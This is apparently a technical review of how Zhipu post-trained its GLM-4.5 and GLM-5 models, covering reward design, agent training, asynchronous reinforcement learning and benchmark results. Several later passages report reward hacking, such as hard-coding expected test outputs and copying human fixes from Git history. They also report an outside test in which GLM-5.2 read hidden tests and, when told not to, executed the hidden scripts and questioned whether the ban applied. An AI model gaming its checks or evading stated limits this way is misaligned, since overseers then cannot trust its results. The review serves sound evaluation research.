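After the merger, Zhipu ran a last round of reinforcement learning to improve the model's answers more broadly. It combined feedback from fixed rules, a reward model trained on human preferences, and other language models that graded the answers. Zhipu also trained the model on single function calls in this round.

The broadest part used only about 5,000 prompts, spread over 139 narrow categories, or about 36 in each. Annotators compared answers for qualities such as instruction following, safety and factual correctness, and their choices trained the reward model. A model judge also graded answers, using one set of criteria for questions with a known answer and another for those without. Hou and colleagues had found in *Does RLHF Scale?* that adding prompts helped little, so a small, balanced set is a reasonable choice. But Zhipu disclosed less than it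 had in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. It didn't give the number of comparisons or the reward model's accuracy, or explain how it weighted human against machine feedback.

Another part of the training taught the model to follow detailed instructions. The team listed 151 types of constraint in seven groups, covering content, format and other requirements, and wrote difficult prompts for each type. Rules can check whether an answer has fewer than 100 words or ends with a question, but not whether it is any good, so a model rewarded by rules alone could meet the word limit with nonsense. The team therefore added a reward model and a critique model. This makes the reward harder to exploit, because an answer has to satisfy three scorers with different weaknesses. *GLM-5* later describes reward models that output a single score as the most prone to exploitation, and judges that write out an evaluation as harder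 to exploit but noisier.

In a run with this training alone, the reward rose together with the score on SysBench, which tests whether a model follows standing instructions over a conversation. The team reports no clear evidence of reward hacking, or exploiting the scorer's mistakes, up to about 1,000 steps. The SysBench result supports this, because a model that only exploited scoring mistakes would probably have stopped improving on an outside test. However, SysBench measures the same skill that the training rewarded, so it would hardly detect duller writing or less accurate facts. Reward hacking could also still begin after step 1,000.

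The released model followed instructions about as well as its competitors. It scored 81.0 on SysBench, fifth among ten models that ranged from 77.4 to 83.3. On IFEval, which uses a program to check whether responses meet set constraints, it scored 86.1 and ranked eighth of ten, slightly behind GLM-4.5-Air and ahead of two DeepSeek models.

The last part dealt with rare faults, such as mixing languages, endless repetition and broken formatting. Each may affect less than 1 percent of answers, so they rarely come up in ordinary training. If a fault occurs in 0.5 percent of answers, only 4 percent of groups of eight answers will contain an example, and the penalty will have no effect on the rest. The team therefore collected prompts that often trigger such faults. If a prompt produces a faulty answer one time in five, 83 percent of groups will contain at least one. The method is simple and probably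 effective, but the team doesn't report how common the faults were before and after.

### How people rated its answers

To test the model in conversation, the team collected 660 prompts from real use: 392 in English, 108 in Chinese and 160 in other languages. GLM-4.5, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2 (from the Chinese company Moonshot) answered each one. An evaluator saw the answers in random order, without the models' reasoning, and scored them from 0 to 10.

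| Average score | GLM-4.5 | DeepSeek-R1-0528 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.66 | 8.62 | 8.13 |
| Chinese | 8.37 | 8.05 | 7.03 |
| Other languages | 8.49 | 8.27 | 6.63 |

GLM-4.5 came first in all three groups, but its lead over DeepSeek in English was only 0.04 points. If the difference between two models' scores on a prompt has a standard deviation of about 2 points, the standard error for the English prompts is 0.10, so the two models effectively tied in English. Over all 660 prompts, the lead was 0.13 with a standard error of 0.08, which is at best weak evidence that GLM-4.5 was better. Its lead over Kimi K2 was too large to be due to chance, though GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek used long reasoning and Kimi K2 did not.

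The averages also don't show how scores varied by type of task. In English, GLM-4.5 scored 8.61 in text generation, well ahead of DeepSeek's 7.83. It scored the lowest of the three on factual questions, with 8.82 to Kimi K2's 8.86 and DeepSeek's 9.00, although the team also names these questions as a particular strength. It came last in programming too.

One person scored all the answers in each batch of comparisons, so no model in a batch had a stricter grader than another. But without a second scorer, the team couldn't measure how often evaluators would have agreed, as it could have with the two annotators per pair in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. Any preference an evaluator had for a certain style would also affect every score in the batch. Zhipu chose the prompts and ran the test itself, and *GLM-4.5* doesn't describe the evaluators.

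The choice of test cases was a larger problem in a blind test of translation. The team picked 100 passages that existing tools commonly mistranslate, many of them with internet slang or nicknames, which put specialised translation models at a disadvantage. GLM-4.5 averaged 1.71 out of 3, and the best of three specialised models averaged 0.65. A general model's wider knowledge probably helps with slang, but a fair estimate of the gap would need passages chosen without regard to which systems mistranslate them.

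## GLM-4.5's training as an agent

One of the three specialist models that Zhipu merged into GLM-4.5 learned to search the web, repair software and operate other programs over many steps. Mathematics problems with known answers are plentiful, but few tasks that take many steps have a reliable way to check the result, and WebRL had started with only about 1,200. Zhipu therefore put much of its work on the agent into creating tasks.

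### Questions, issues and simulated users

A good training question for a search agent is hard to answer but easy to check. *DeepDive* (Lu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to write such questions and reports that Zhipu used questions from both to train GLM-4.5 and its successor, GLM-4.6.

The automatic method starts from a knowledge graph, a database of people, places and other entities with the relations between them. A program walks from one entity to the next for five to nine steps. It considers only entities with four to eight onward links. Entities with more links tend to be famous, which makes the answer predictable, and those with fewer often lead nowhere. A language model picks the candidate that best fits the path so far. The answer is an attribute of the last entity. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro makes the clues vaguer, for instance by turning a date into a range. In a short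 invented example, the path might lead from a novelist to her university, its founder, his birthplace and a bridge there. The finished question would ask when the bridge opened, without naming the bridge or anything else on the path.

A model with basic search, such as GPT-4o, then tried each question four times, and the team dropped every question it solved at least once. This removes easy questions but keeps broken ones. If the blurred clues fit two bridges, or the database has the wrong year, the model will probably fail all four times and the question will stay.

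In the other method, annotators work with OpenAI's o3. They look for websites rich in facts, choose an entity and write a question that hides the key details. Then o3 tries to answer it, and the annotator discards the question if o3 gets it wrong or if several answers are plausible. This catches most broken questions, but it also excludes any that o3 can't solve. The annotators produced 2,997 questions in English and 275 in Chinese, and the knowledge graphs yielded 3,250.

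Coding tasks were easier to find. Developers on GitHub report faults as "issues" and propose fixes as "pull requests", often with unit tests. The team turned a large collection of these into tasks with runnable tests, and ran each task in a sandbox, where the agent can't damage anything outside it.

For general tool use, the team collected real tools, including servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to software. The team also had language models simulate more tools and write the tasks. "Existing LLMs", which *GLM-4.5* doesn't name, then attempted the tasks, with another model playing the user where a task called for conversation. Several judge agents decided whether each attempt had succeeded, and only successes went into the SFT data.

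If the unnamed models came from other companies, this was distillation from competitors. Lu and colleagues first trained their own search agent on 858 examples from Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, but that agent is a separate model, so this doesn't show what Zhipu used for GLM-4.5. It is better documented that American models helped write GLM-4.5's search questions. Gemini made the clues vaguer, and o3 assisted the annotators.

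### A coding attempt from issue to reward

Suppose an issue reports that a function converts "1h30" to 60 minutes instead of 90. The agent receives the issue's text and a copy of the project. One rollout, or complete attempt, might go as follows.

| Step | The agent writes | The sandbox returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a search for the function's name | the file and line number |
| 2 | a command to open the file | 60 lines of code |
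| 3 | a short script that converts "1h30" | 60 |
| 4 | a change to the function | confirmation |
| 5 | a command to run the project's tests | 41 passed, 1 failed |
| 6 | a corrected change and the same tests | 42 passed |
| 7 | a command to submit | nothing |

A program then runs the task's unit tests. In the simplest case, the whole attempt gets a reward of 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. For a search task, the reward depends on whether the final answer is right. As in the reasoning training, each attempt's advantage is its reward minus its group's average, so if three of eight attempts at this issue pass, each of those three has an advantage of +0.625.

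Every token that the agent wrote in the successful attempt gets the same +0.625, including the faulty change in step 4. Training also makes useful steps in a failed attempt less likely, such as finding the right function and reproducing the fault. Over many attempts these errors tend to cancel, because useful steps occur more often in successful attempts, but the signal about any one step gets weaker as tasks get longer. WebRL had used a value model to credit each action separately, and *GLM-4.5* describes nothing similar.

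Text from the sandbox doesn't count in the loss. To see why, let $a_t$ be what the agent writes at step $t$, $o_t$ the reply from the environment, and $h_t$ everything before that step. The log-probability of the whole attempt is

$$\log p_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t) + \sum_t \log P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The second sum depends on the sandbox, not on the model's parameters $\theta$, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. If training treated the sandbox's replies as text the model wrote, it would make lines like "42 passed" more likely after a successful attempt, and the model might learn to invent test results instead of running the tests. The replies still influence training because the agent reads them before choosing its next step.

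The team also ended an attempt, with a reward of zero, as soon as the agent made a malformed tool call. This is a strong incentive on long tasks, because an agent that gets the format wrong in 0.5 percent of its calls would lose 22 percent of its 50-call attempts. Stopping early also saves computing time. In *DeepDive*, giving zero reward for any badly formatted step raised accuracy by about 2 points, or roughly five questions, on a sample of 266 BrowseComp questions.

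The team also made the right format easier to produce. Most models write function calls in JSON, which requires a backslash before every quotation mark inside code. GLM-4.5 instead puts each parameter between tags, so it can write most code without adding backslashes. The team reports that function calling worked as well as before, but gives no figures.

### Matching each call or completing the task

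Zhipu trained function calling in two ways. In step-by-step training, annotators supply the correct call $a_t^*$ for each step, and the model has to reproduce it exactly, including the function's name and every parameter. In end-to-end training, the model makes all the calls itself, and the reward depends on whether it completes the task. With $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equal to 1 if a condition holds and 0 otherwise, the two rewards are

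$$r_{\text{step}} = \mathbb{1}[a_t \text{ well formed}]\;\mathbb{1}[a_t = a_t^*],$$

$$r_{\text{task}} = \mathbb{1}[a_1,\dots,a_T \text{ all well formed}]\;\mathbb{1}[\text{task completed}].$$

Step-by-step matching shows exactly which call was wrong, such as one with a date in the wrong format. However, it also rejects good alternatives. If a user asks for the weather in Beijing and Shanghai and the annotated solution looks up Beijing first, a model that starts with Shanghai gets no reward. And because the earlier calls come from the training data, the model gets no practice in correcting its own mistakes, such as cancelling a flight it booked for the wrong day.

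End-to-end training provides that practice. The model sees the results of its own calls, and in some tasks it has to get missing information from a simulated user. It can therefore learn to plan, ask questions and recover from errors in ways no annotator wrote down. But it receives only one reward for a task that may take 20 calls, and the reward doesn't show which call decided the result. Fixed rules check whether the model completed some tasks, and a model judge checks the others, so the judge's mistakes become part of the reward.

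Step-by-step training takes less time than training on whole tasks because single calls are short, so the team included it in its general reinforcement learning. For whole tasks, the team trained separate specialist models and then distilled them into the main model.

### Starting again from a better model

Reinforcement learning on long tasks is slow, so the team alternated it with SFT, which is faster. It first trained a model on the initial SFT data and improved it by reinforcement learning for a set number of steps or until progress stopped. It then replaced the initial SFT data with the improved model's answers, ran SFT again, and resumed reinforcement learning on harder tasks from this better starting point. The team calls this iterative self-distillation.

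The approach is plausible because imitating a successful attempt takes far less computation than finding one. It should also reduce the influence of the unnamed models' style, since in later rounds the agent imitates its own work. But the team published no comparison with a run that continued reinforcement learning for the same computing time, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The finished agent also did better when it could take more turns. On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, GLM-4.5's accuracy rose smoothly as it browsed more. A coding agent can similarly use extra turns to write tests and correct its work.

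More turns don't always lead to a better answer. Lu and colleagues had their 32-billion-parameter agent answer each of the 266 sampled questions eight times. A single attempt was right 12.0 percent of the time. Choosing the most common answer raised this to 18.8 percent, and choosing the answer from the attempt with the fewest tool calls raised it to 24.8 percent. A higher turn limit lets the agent finish hard searches, but a long search is often a sign that it hasn't found anything convincing.

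### Slow attempts and idle processors

Some coding attempts end after a few minutes and others run for much longer. If the training program waits for all of them before updating the model, most processors stand idle. Suppose eight processors each run one attempt, and the attempts take 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 30 minutes. The update has to wait 30 minutes, so the processors work for only 60 of their combined 240 minutes.

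Zhipu's training software, slime, avoids this by dividing the processors into two groups. One group generates attempts, starting a new one whenever one ends. The other updates the model from finished attempts and periodically sends the new parameters to the first group. For mathematics and short programming problems, where attempts involve no slow outside tools, the team found it more efficient to alternate between generating attempts and training on the same processors.

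*GLM-4.5* doesn't report how much time the separation saved. *MOLT* (2026) reports that asynchronous training, which doesn't wait for the slowest attempts, was 2.40 times as fast as synchronous training in another system. But with asynchronous training, a long attempt may come from a version of the model several updates old, a problem Zhipu took up again with GLM-5.

The project page for *slime* lists it as the training software for Zhipu's models from GLM-4.5 to GLM-5.2. Agents run inside very different programs, such as coding tools and browsers. According to LMSYS's *slime* (2025), such a program needs no modification to send its requests to slime instead of a commercial model, so the agent can train in the same software it will use later.

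### Results in July 2025

Zhipu published these scores with the model. BFCL tests function calling. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real GitHub issues, and Terminal-Bench has tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

| | GLM-4.5 | OpenAI o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-Bench, retail | 79.7 | 70.4 | 80.5 | 81.4 | 73.9 |
| TAU-Bench, airline | 60.4 | 52.0 | 60.0 | 59.6 | 51.2 |
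| BFCL V3 | 77.8 | 72.4 | 75.2 | 74.4 | 71.1 |
| BrowseComp | 26.4 | 49.7 | 14.7 | 18.8 | 7.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 64.2 | 69.1 | 70.4 | 67.8 | 65.4 |
| Terminal-Bench | 37.5 | 30.2 | 35.5 | 43.2 | 25.0 |

GLM-4.5 averaged 70.1 on the two parts of TAU-Bench, level with both Claude models. It solved 31 fewer SWE-bench issues than Claude Sonnet 4 and found just over half as many BrowseComp answers as o3. These scores are now out of date. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed GLM 5.3 at 95.4 percent and Claude Opus 5 at 97.0 percent.

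The TAU-Bench scores depend partly on the simulated customer. Zhipu used an "optimized" one and published its instructions. This customer never relaxes a requirement, and doesn't end the conversation until the agent has done everything and checked that it missed nothing. If the result is wrong, the customer carries on, which effectively gives the agent another chance. A real customer might accept the wrong refund without noticing. *GLM-4.5* doesn't say whether the competitors' scores came from the same simulator. If they didn't, the comparison probably favours GLM-4.5, which had also trained with simulated users.

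The BrowseComp score has a similar weakness, because annotators wrote the o3-assisted questions to resemble that test and drew on its nine subject areas. Lu and colleagues found almost no copied wording, but the resemblance still affected scores. When they trained their 32-billion-parameter agent on these questions instead of those from knowledge graphs, its BrowseComp score rose from 15.3 to 22.2 percent (the running text gives 20.8). Its score on SEAL-0, which tests whether an agent can choose between differing search results, fell from 25.5 to 23.0 percent. GLM-4.5 shows the same pattern. With browsing tools, it led Claude Sonnet 4 by 26.4 to 14.7 on BrowseComp but trailed it by 36.0 to 37.8 on SEAL-0. The BrowseComp lead was therefore real, but it is weaker evidence of general search ability than its size suggests.

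OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains that some of the benchmark's tests reject correct solutions, and that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce original human fixes. Zhipu trained GLM-4.5 on GitHub issues, pull requests and code changes during specialised training after pre-training, and on more issues and pull requests during agent training. The description of these data mentions no step to exclude the benchmark's projects.

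Zhipu also ran its own test, CC-Bench, with 52 programming tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. A human expert worked through each task with every model, adjusting the requests until the model finished or failed.

| GLM-4.5 against | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.4% | 9.6% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 53.9% | 17.3% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 80.8% | 7.7% | 11.5% |

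GLM-4.5 won 21 tasks against Claude Sonnet 4, tied 5 and lost 26. A difference of five tasks could easily be chance, so the test can't show which model was better. The lead over Qwen3-Coder, 42 wins to 6, is far too large to be chance. The expert's requests changed with each model's output, so the expert's skill and expectations could have influenced the results, and *GLM-4.5* doesn't mention hiding the models' names. But Zhipu published the tasks and the full record of every attempt, so outsiders can check them.

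### What the rewards didn't check

Apart from the format rule, the coding and search agents learned only from results. A search agent can ignore what its tools return and guess the answer from memory. A coding agent can hard-code the outputs the tests expect without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes both as common forms of reward hacking in agents. GLM-4.5's team made guessing harder by choosing obscure questions, and hoped for "dense, reliable rewards" because a program could check the results. But one check at the end of a 50-step attempt isn't a dense reward, and unit tests check only the cases their writers thought of.

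A solution can pass the tests without cheating and still be poor. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of the original projects reviewed passing solutions and would have rejected about half. The solutions came from Claude and GPT-5 agents, but the same problem could affect any model trained mainly to pass tests, because that reward doesn't encourage tidy or maintainable code. It also doesn't discourage an agent from deleting files it shouldn't touch if the tests don't detect the deletion.

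Lu and colleagues show that a small penalty for repetitive searches can help. They measured how much the keywords of an agent's searches overlapped and deducted up to 0.1 from its reward when searches were repetitive. The agent then made about 14 percent fewer tool calls and became somewhat more accurate late in training. It still tended to search longer than necessary, which they attribute to training mainly on difficult questions.

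### Tests by outsiders

Nilenso's *Reference Tables* provides the most detailed outside evidence on GLM-4.5 as a coding agent. It analyzes four models' attempts at the 730 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench. GLM-4.5 solved 35.5 percent, about level with GPT-5 (36.3), behind Claude Sonnet 4.5 (43.7) and well ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro (19.5). This is a good result for Zhipu because OpenAI and Anthropic released their models after GLM-4.5, and it is better evidence than the company's own tests.

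In the records, GLM-4.5 spent 26 percent of its steps checking its changes, compared with 5 percent for GPT-5. It switched from editing to testing an average of 3.7 times per attempt, more often than any of the other three models. One would expect training that rewards passing tests to produce this habit, though the records can't establish the cause. The checking was often inadequate. GLM-4.5 ran at least one check before 586 of its 595 submit commands, but almost two thirds of the solutions it submitted failed the benchmark's tests.

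An agent can cheat on SWE-Bench Pro by looking up the answer. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026) explains that a copied project may include its later history, where an agent can find the human fix with a few commands in the version-control program Git. GLM-4.5 looked at Git's status or history only 13 times in 730 attempts, while Sonnet 4.5 did so 652 times. Many of these checks were probably innocent, and GLM-4.5 made so few that copying from the history can explain at most a few of its 259 solutions. It could still have cheated in other ways, such as by reading test files.

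Tests of GLM-4.5 or GLM-4.6 designed to catch such behaviour are hard to find. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) tested a later model, GLM-5.2, which read hidden tests or solutions in 45 percent of runs under one prompt and 3 percent under another. In one run where the prompt forbade reading the folder that held them, the model executed the hidden scripts, then considered whether the ban applied only to reading.

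## GLM-5 and its successors, trained on long tasks without waiting (2026)

When training doesn't wait for the slowest attempts, processors stay busy, but the model learns from attempts by its older versions. Zhipu accepted this problem with GLM-4.5 and worked on it in 2026, when its agents' tasks grew from minutes to hours. GLM-5, released in February, has 744 billion parameters, about twice as many as GLM-4.5, and uses 40 billion of them for each token. Its post-training also follows a different plan from GLM-4.5's.

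### One model through every stage

For GLM-4.5, Zhipu had trained three specialist models separately and merged them. It instead trained GLM-5 in sequence, starting with SFT and then applying reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent work and general conversation, one after another. Specialist models still helped produce the SFT data. When an example attempt contained a mistake, the team kept the mistake in the text but left it out of the loss, so the model learned to write the correction but not the mistake.

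The reasoning stage mixed mathematics, science, code and problems that need tools in roughly equal parts, with a reward of 1 or 0. The team chose problems that GLM-4.7, the previous version, rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as the American GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve, which helped show that the problems were solvable. For GLM-4.5, a hard problem had qualified if the model itself solved it once in 512 attempts.

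Much of the difficulty in this stage came from software. One program generates answers and another computes the updates, and the two can give slightly different probabilities for the same token even when their parameters are identical. Training therefore ignored any token for which one probability was more than twice the other. GLM-5 also selects only 2,048 earlier tokens to attend to at each position. Fast selection routines didn't always pick the same tokens for the same input, which made performance fall drastically within a few training steps. A slower routine that picked consistently solved this.

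The agent stage used more than 10,000 software tasks with runnable tests, in nine programming languages, as well as terminal and search tasks. The general stage came last and rewarded correctness, a natural and sympathetic manner, and quality on specific tasks such as translation. The team included answers written by human experts in this stage because training only on model-written text tended to make the style wordy and formulaic. *GLM-5* gives no figures for the effect.

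### Distillation from the model's own past

When a model is trained in stages, each stage can damage what an earlier one taught, a problem Zhipu had already met in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. The team countered it with distillation, using the models from the end of earlier stages as teachers. The introduction to *GLM-5* describes this distillation as running throughout the sequence, but the detailed account makes it the final stage.

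It works as follows. The program takes a prompt from one teacher's own training set, for example a mathematics problem from the reasoning stage. The current model, the student, writes one answer. The teacher writes nothing and only computes how likely it would have been to write each token of the student's answer. The advantage of each token is then

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

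Suppose the student has reached a doubtful result and can continue with "therefore" or "wait". After the general stage, the student gives these words probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The reasoning teacher, which checks its work more often, gives each 0.5. If the student writes "wait", the advantage is log(0.5/0.2) = +0.92, and if it writes "therefore", the advantage is log(0.5/0.8) = −0.47. Training makes "wait" more likely until the student's probabilities match the teacher's and both advantages are zero. The average advantage, 0.2 × 0.92 − 0.8 × 0.47 = −0.19, is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between student and teacher, so raising it makes the student more like the teacher. The KL penalty in RLHF uses the same quantity to keep a model near its starting point, while training here uses it to move the model back towards an earlier version of itself.

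GLM-4.5 merged its specialists by ordinary SFT on their finished answers. A student trained this way learns only from the teacher's text, so it gets no guidance on what to do after a mistake the teacher wouldn't have made. GLM-5 learns from its own text, including its mistakes, and gets a separate signal for every token. It also needs only one answer per prompt, because the teacher provides the baseline that a group of answers provides in GRPO. But a student can't learn a good continuation it never generates, and copying a teacher offers no obvious way to surpass it.

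The two engines also affect this formula, because the teacher's probability comes from the generating engine and the student's from the training engine. Small differences therefore remain even when student and teacher are identical. The team planned to fix this later. It published no scores from before and after the distillation, so outsiders can't tell how much the model had forgotten or how much it recovered.

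### Attempts from an outdated model

In agent training, the processors that generate attempts receive new parameters only every few updates. An attempt may therefore begin under version 40 of the model, continue under versions 41 and 42, and be used for training when the model is already at version 44.

Attempts made by an older version of the model don't accurately reflect how the current one performs. Suppose an agent succeeds 60 percent of the time if it runs the tests before submitting a fix and 30 percent if it doesn't. The old version ran the tests in 20 percent of its attempts, so it succeeded in 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 percent of them. The current version runs the tests in 50 percent of its attempts, so it would succeed 45 percent of the time.

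The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each choice by its probability now divided by its probability then. With $\mu$ for the old version and $g$ for any quantity to average,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \mu}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\mu(a)}\, g(a)\right] = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\, g(a) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[g(a)\big].$$

Running the tests gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and submitting at once gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2.5 × 60 + 0.8 × 0.625 × 30 = 45 percent, which is the correct value.

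To calculate these weights in the usual way, the team would have needed to keep a copy of every version that had contributed to an attempt. It instead recorded each token's probability at the moment of writing. It also recorded the tokens themselves, since turning text back into tokens can split words differently and attach rewards to the wrong ones. With $\rho_t$ for the ratio of a token's current probability to its recorded one, the objective is

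$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[f(\rho_t)\, A_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\big], \qquad f(\rho) = \begin{cases} \rho & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon_\ell < \rho < 1+\varepsilon_h, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Zhipu doesn't give GLM-5's limits, so the table uses 0.2 and 4, which its researchers later used in a coding experiment. As in the earlier example, three of eight attempts succeed, so the advantage is +0.625 for a success and −0.375 for a failure.

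| Probability when written | Probability now | Ratio | Push in a successful attempt | Push in a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | +0.75 | −0.45 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | +1.56 | −0.94 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

In a failed attempt, PPO's clipping would keep the token in the third row at its full weight, for a push of −1.69, and many such tokens can wreck a model. Zhipu's rule removes them. The drawback is that a habit that leads to failure and has quickly become more common isn't corrected until newer attempts arrive.

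Even inside the limits, the correction is approximate, because it adjusts for the choice of one token but not for how likely the current model was to reach that point. An exact correction would multiply the ratios of all the earlier tokens, but that product can become very large. For example, a thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000.

Finally, the team discarded attempts that were too old, judging each by the oldest model version that had contributed to it. If the limit were four versions, an attempt begun under version 40 could still train version 44 but not version 45. Long attempts are the most likely to exceed the limit and often come from the hardest tasks, so a strict limit would shift training towards easy ones. The team also removed attempts that had failed because a sandbox crashed. If more than half of a group remained, the team filled the gaps by repeating valid attempts.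 Otherwise, it dropped the group. *GLM-5* includes no experiments on any of these rules.

### SAO, one attempt per task

Waiting for a whole group of attempts to finish makes the earlier ones more out of date than they need to be. In the earlier example of eight attempts that take between 2 and 30 minutes, GRPO can't compute the average until the last one ends, so the first waits 28 minutes while training continues to change the model. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces SAO, a method that makes only one attempt at each task and trains on it as soon as it finishes. Hou and Li, the two lead authors, did the work as interns at Zhipu, which used SAO to train GLM-5.2.

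Without a group of attempts to average, SAO needs another way to estimate the expected reward, so it brings back PPO's value model, which GRPO had removed. Like WebRL's value model, this one can also assign credit to single steps within an attempt.

The sandbox's replies complicate this, because the agent doesn't write them. SAO skips them, comparing the value $V$ at the last token of one action, $a_i$, with the value at the first token of the next:

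$$\delta = r + \gamma V(a_{i+1,\text{first}}) - V(a_{i,\text{last}}),$$

where $r$ is any reward received at that point and $\gamma$ a discount for later rewards. If the estimate is 0.4 when the agent finishes a command and 0.9 once it has seen that all the tests pass, the difference is +0.5 without a discount. The value model never has to make a prediction in the middle of the test output.

A poor value model would distort every update, so most of SAO's other changes concern how the value model is trained. SAO first pre-trains it on a large body of data, then updates it twice for each update of the agent during reinforcement learning. SAO keeps the value model's attention layers frozen because they had caused very large and erratic updates.

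Hou and colleagues tested SAO on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a much smaller model than GLM-5. The first four tests below are mathematics competitions, in which the model could use Python. Both forms of reinforcement learning used the mask on outdated tokens.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT Nov. 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
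| GRPO with the mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

SAO leads on every test, by about 4 points in mathematics. The lead on SWE-bench is 14 issues out of 500, which could be chance. The mask made a much bigger difference than the change from groups to single attempts. Without it, GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its last valid scores were only slightly above the starting ones. (Some of the printed starting scores with and without Python appear to be swapped, but this doesn't affect the comparison of methods.)

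The team also removed or replaced parts of SAO.

| | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| One update of the value model per batch | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| Attention layers not frozen | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| VAPO, an earlier method with a value model, without the mask | 91.3 | 69.0 |
| Average of a task's last eight rewards in place of the value model | 79.8 | 55.3 |

The model in the last row hardly improved on its starting point, which shows that single attempts are of little use without a good estimate of the expected reward. The other changes affected the two test scores differently. Freezing the attention layers raised the AIME score by 6.7 points, or two of its 30 problems, but made almost no difference on BeyondAIME, while the second update of the value model mattered more on BeyondAIME. In another comparison, giving all tokens of one turn the same credit lowered the BeyondAIME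 score after 400 steps from 66.8 to 62.8 or less.

Hou and colleagues call pre-training of the value model essential but report no run without it. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) report one in *Li2SAO*. They work at the Chinese retailer JD.com and couldn't get Zhipu's value model, so they reproduced SAO on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, starting with an untrained value model. On mathematics without tools, their version was 11.1 points behind GRPO after 200 steps and 1.7 behind after 500. With a Python tool, it was 6.0 points behind after 100 steps and 1.4 ahead after 500. At first, the value model predicted results worse than a constant guess, and the agent learned from its errors. The final lead with tools is small, but it makes sense that SAO compared better with GRPO there, because credit for single steps matters more when an attempt contains several decisions. To overcome the weak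 start, Bai and colleagues train with groups of attempts until the value model is reliable, then switch to single attempts.

*BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that stale data affects the value model too. In the example above, a value model that learned from the old attempts would expect a success rate of 36 percent when the current agent's is 45. The team, led from Baidu, measured a larger error near the start of an attempt than near the end, so comparing values at different points can credit the wrong steps. An error that was the same everywhere would only add noise, like an untypical reference answer in *ChatGLM-RLHF*. SAO's mask corrects the agent's updates but not the value model's targets. When the team also corrected the targets, training on a set of web-search questions produced a score 9.8 percent higher, in relative terms, than the best method without that correction,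 and stayed stable on attempts 50 updates old.

SAO also needs tuning for each kind of task. Hou and colleagues let token ratios range from 0.7 to 6 in mathematics and from 0.2 to 4 in coding. *Dual-Loop Agent Specialization* (2026) describes this tuning and the extra value model as drawbacks of the method, but reasonable ones for long tasks.

Training on one attempt per task also suits learning from real users, who give feedback on one answer rather than eight. In a simulation, Hou and colleagues had GLM-4.7 reward a cute writing style, then a melodramatic one, then a classical one. The model being trained followed each change, and it adapted faster with a value model than with the average of the last 128 rewards in its place. They warn that doing this with real users would need stronger safeguards and a privacy review.

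### How good GLM-5 was

The first four rows below come from Zhipu's own tests. The last two come from Artificial Analysis, which compared models on office work, and SWE-rebench, which tested them on recent GitHub issues they are less likely to have seen in training.

| | GLM-5 | GLM-4.7 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, text only | 30.5 | 24.8 | 28.4 | 37.2 | 35.4 |
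| SWE-bench Verified | 77.8 | 73.8 | 80.9 | 76.2 | 80.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 56.2 | 41.0 | 59.3 | 54.2 | 54.0 |
| BrowseComp | 75.9 | 67.5 | 57.8 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| GDPval-AA (rating) | 1,409 | 1,198 | 1,400 | 1,201 | 1,462 |
| SWE-rebench, January 2026 | 42.1 | 41.3 | 43.8 | 46.7 | 51.7 |

GLM-5 improved on GLM-4.7 in every row and was close to the best Western models in most. Much of its lead on BrowseComp came from how Zhipu ran the test. GLM-5 scored 55.3 when it kept its whole search history, 62.0 when the program hid the results of all but the last five rounds, and 75.9 when the program also cleared the history whenever it grew too long.

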